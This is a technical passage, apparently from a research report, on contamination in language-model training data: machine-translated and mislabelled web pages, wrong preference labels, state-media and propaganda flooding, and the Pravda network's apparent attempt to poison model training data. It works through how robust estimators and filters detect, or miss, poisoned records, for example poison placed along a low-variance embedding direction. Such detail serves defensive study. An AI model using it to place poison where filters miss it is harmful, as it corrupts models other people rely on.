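The highest measured shares of contamination come from languages with little text online. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined all 143,708 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4, a widely used multilingual web corpus. They found that 42.2 percent came from known Yiddish sources, 29.8 percent appeared to be machine translations, and 21.9 percent were in Hebrew, which uses the same script. The remaining 6.2 percent were fragments, mixed pages and small sources that they could not classify. Even if all of these were genuine, genuine Yiddish would make up less than half of the pages.

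These shares come from a count of every page, so they have no sampling error, and any error comes from the rules for sorting pages. The classifier that separated Hebrew from Yiddish agreed with the language codes in web addresses on 99.6 percent of the 50,030 pages with such codes. The machine-translated share is a lower bound because it includes only pages whose addresses marked them as one of many language versions of a site.

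Detecting machine translation from the text alone is much harder. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested three language models from 2025. On English versions of European Union documents, Claude Opus 4 flagged 23 percent of the machine translations and 26 percent of the human ones. Because s and f are nearly equal, the correction formula divides by almost zero, so the number of flags can't be used to estimate the true share of machine translations. Classifiers trained for the task did well on familiar material but missed many more machine translations when their training data had not included the translation system or the subject.

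For *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) instead had a native speaker read 100 examples from each of several corpora of Lombard, a language of northern Italy. In HPLT 3.0, 12 of the 100 were usable, though the true share could be between 7 and 20 percent from sampling error alone. In CulturaX, 93 of the 100 were boilerplate, almost all of it short, bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and stations. The reader accepted the first copy of a template and rejected the repeats, so the count depends on that rule.

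Automatic checks do not always bring contamination below 20 percent. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), native speakers rejected 26.9 percent of the translated test questions they reviewed, all of which had passed an automated quality check. The questions were for a benchmark, but a developer could filter translated training data with the same kind of automated check.

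### Wrong labels in preference data

Preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use it to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual share of wrong labels at 5 to 20 percent.

A wrong preference label can be undetectable by any method based on distances. Let x be the embedding of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Swapping the label turns x into −x, which changes neither the record's distance from zero nor the product xxᵀ, so a scatter matrix centred at zero also stays the same. But if a share ε of the labels is swapped at random, the mean of x shrinks from μ to (1 − 2ε)μ. An analyst who knows ε can correct the mean by dividing it by 1 − 2ε, but this also multiplies the sampling noise by 1/(1 − 2ε). The *Guide* describes a corrected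 training loss with the same divisor, which is zero at ε = 50 percent.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues searched five public data sets with Cleanlab, software that uses a model's predictions to flag labels that are likely to be wrong. The last two columns of the table show what would follow if every flagged label were a random swap.

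| Data set | Source of the labels | Labels flagged | Share of the mean that remains | Noise multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% | 97% | 1.03 |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% | 93% | 1.08 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% | 88% | 1.14 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% | 22% | 4.5 |
| SHP | People | 47.8% | 4% | 22 |

The last two rows probably overstate how many labels are wrong, because a label can also conflict with a model's prediction when the model is wrong or tastes differ. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a reward model disagreed with 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF. Reversing those labels improved a model trained on the data, which suggests that more than half of them, or more than 12.5 percent of all labels, were wrong. If 39 percent were wrong and the analyst assumed 25 percent, the corrected mean would still be less than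 half its proper size.

A better estimate requires new labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests relabelling a random 5 percent of the data. For the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, that means about 16,000, enough to estimate the share of disagreements to within one percentage point, though the result is still only as good as the new labels.

### Topics that one source can flood

A single publisher can supply much of the text on a narrow topic or in a small language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) matched the web addresses in two large training corpora against a list of state media outlets. These outlets supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones, but only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. Government-controlled outlets supplied 58.5 percent of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur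 pages. Address matching misses articles that other sites reprint, so the true shares are probably higher.

*SWARM* (2026) searched the web for twenty recurring Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages. Of the pages it kept, 15 percent came from sites on a blocklist of Russian propaganda. This is a share of search results, not of a training corpus. Half of the searches used the propaganda's own wording, which may have raised the share.

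None of these figures measures poisoning, because state media publish mainly for people and a bot that writes about railway stations isn't meant to influence language models. The closest case to an attack is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network's apparent purpose was to flood the training data of language models. TildeOpen's developers excluded its domains from their corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker could reach about 0.13 percent of Common Crawl documents by commenting on other people's pages. A high share of poisoned records is therefore plausible only in a small part of a corpus.

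An estimator's breakdown point is the same for spam and poison, but poison is likely to cause a larger error because an attacker can place records where they do the most harm, while spam lands there only by accident.

### A slice of 1,000 records, 250 of them poisoned

For the slice of 1,000 records about the obscure product, with 768-dimensional embeddings, affine equivariant scatter estimators have a breakdown point of at most 116 bad records, or 11.6 percent. This is less than half the contamination in the slice.

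Suppose the clean embeddings are normally distributed, with variance 25 in 50 directions and variance 1 in the other 718. The poisoned embeddings have the same spread, but their centre lies 6 standard deviations away along u, one of the directions with variance 1. Someone who knew u could separate the two groups almost perfectly. The table shows roughly what other methods would flag if all their estimates were exact. The distance methods use a cutoff that flags 2.5 percent of clean records.

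| Method | Poisoned records flagged, of 250 | Clean records flagged, of 750 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance in all 768 dimensions | 37 | 19 |
| Distance with a regularised scatter matrix | 28 | 19 |
| Distance within the 50 most variable directions | 6 | 19 |
| One round of filtering, clean scatter known | 225 | 45 |
| Position along u | 250 | 1 |

Projecting onto the 50 most variable directions raises the ceiling to 47.5 percent but discards the evidence in this example. The poison increases the variance along u from 1 to 7.75, which makes u only the 51st most variable direction, so the projection drops it. The shift would have to exceed about 11 standard deviations for the projection to keep u. Projection therefore helps only if the bad records differ from the clean ones in a direction of large variance. The projection method must also be robust, because a few extreme records can determine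 which directions an ordinary projection keeps.

Search and bias remain problems even after a good projection. At 25 percent contamination, a search needs about 11 million random draws of 51 records for a 99 percent chance that at least one draw has no contaminated records. The projected slice has 20 records per dimension, and at that ratio several of the estimators that Maronna and Yohai tested still had large errors at 20 percent contamination.

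Regularisation, as in the regularised MCD, keeps all 768 dimensions but assumes that the target matrix resembles the clean scatter. The example in the table gives half the weight to a target with equal variance in every direction, which raises the variance along u from 1 to 1.8 and makes the poison look less unusual. Noise from the other 767 directions, which also affects the unregularised distance, is a larger problem.

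Filtering does much better because it looks for a direction that many records share. Once the analyst rescales the data so that the clean variance is 1 in every direction, the variance along u is 7.75, while sampling noise alone would produce at most about 3.5 in any direction. This rescaling requires knowing the clean scatter matrix. An analyst who knows only that no clean variance exceeds 25 would see nothing suspicious, and the filter would return a mean 1.5 standard deviations off along u. With this few records, filtering also misses shifts below about 2.2 standard deviations. Reweighting filters have a guarantee only below one third contamination, so 25 percent leaves little room for a wrong guess.

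A small trusted sample has too few records to estimate the missing scatter matrix, but it is useful for simpler questions. Checking 50 random records from the slice would narrow the contamination rate only to between about 15 and 39 percent. If a filter has already found two groups, reading ten records from each should show which one is poisoned.

Larger reference sets exist for some purposes, such as the pre-2022 crawls that Visokay and colleagues used. There is good evidence that these crawls contain almost no machine-written text, since a stricter commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages. But any reference set must also resemble the clean part of the slice. Old crawls contain nothing about a product launched in 2025, so every clean page about it could look abnormal.

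The analyst could also estimate the scatter by pooling related slices. Adding nineteen clean slices of the same size would bring the total to 20,000 records and dilute the poison to 1.25 percent. The analyst could then rescale the original slice with the pooled matrix and filter it separately. Searching the whole pool for the poison is less promising, because the poison's extra variance is lost in the sampling noise beyond about 100,000 records. Pooling assumes that the slices share the same scatter, and it fails if a direction varies little in one slice but widely in another. The 36 percent detection rate that Visokay and colleagues used for all non-English text is a pooled estimate of this kind, and they warn that it does not represent any individual language.

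Someone who only wants to describe the slice doesn't need the scatter matrix. If an attacker added 250 poisoned records to 750 clean ones, 375 clean records and anywhere from 0 to 250 poisoned ones lie below the clean median on a quality score. When all 1,000 records are sorted by that score, the clean median must therefore lie between the 375th and 625th scores. If the attacker instead replaced 250 of 1,000 clean records, the original median could lie anywhere between the 250th and 750th scores.

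These bounds require no assumption about the shape of the data, only an upper limit on the number of bad records, and they fail if that limit is too low. If the scores are normally distributed and the poisoned records are added to the clean ones, the range is at most about one standard deviation wide, apart from sampling noise. That width reflects real uncertainty, but it is often too large for the range to be useful, and the range does not identify any poisoned records.

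### When the bad records are the majority

Suppose a slice splits into group A, with 400 records, and group B, with 600. Any statistic computed from these 1,000 vectors gives the same result whether A is genuine and B is spam or the reverse, so it cannot be right in both cases. An analyst who knows that less than half of the slice is bad can rule out that B is spam, but that knowledge comes from outside the slice. Without it, a more accurate estimator or a larger sample does not help. List-decodable methods can return the centres of both groups but cannot choose between them.

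In the Lombard part of CulturaX, bot-written entries make up over 90 percent of the sample and closely resemble one another. An estimator based on the most compact half of the data would therefore probably fit these entries and flag the real Lombard prose.

If 60 percent of preference labels are swapped, the mean of x moves from μ to −0.2μ, exactly where it would be if the true mean were −μ and 40 percent of the labels were swapped. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60 percent of cases in one robot-control data set and 55 percent in another. The researchers could measure this only because they had the true reward.

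Katz and colleagues had no such answer key for Yiddish, so they used outside information. They checked by hand which outlets publish real Yiddish. For samples of 50 domains, they also counted each site's language versions in a separate web index. The suspected translations averaged 25 versions, and the native outlets averaged fewer than one. They also found that words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 10.2 percent of the content words on pages from native sources, but only 3.6 percent on the suspected translations.

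Most of the suspect domains that Katz and colleagues inspected offered gambling, games or pornography. Native Yiddish speakers today live mostly in strictly religious Jewish communities, which are very unlikely to publish such sites. Some cases still required judgement, because government sites also publish in many languages and some have genuine Yiddish pages.
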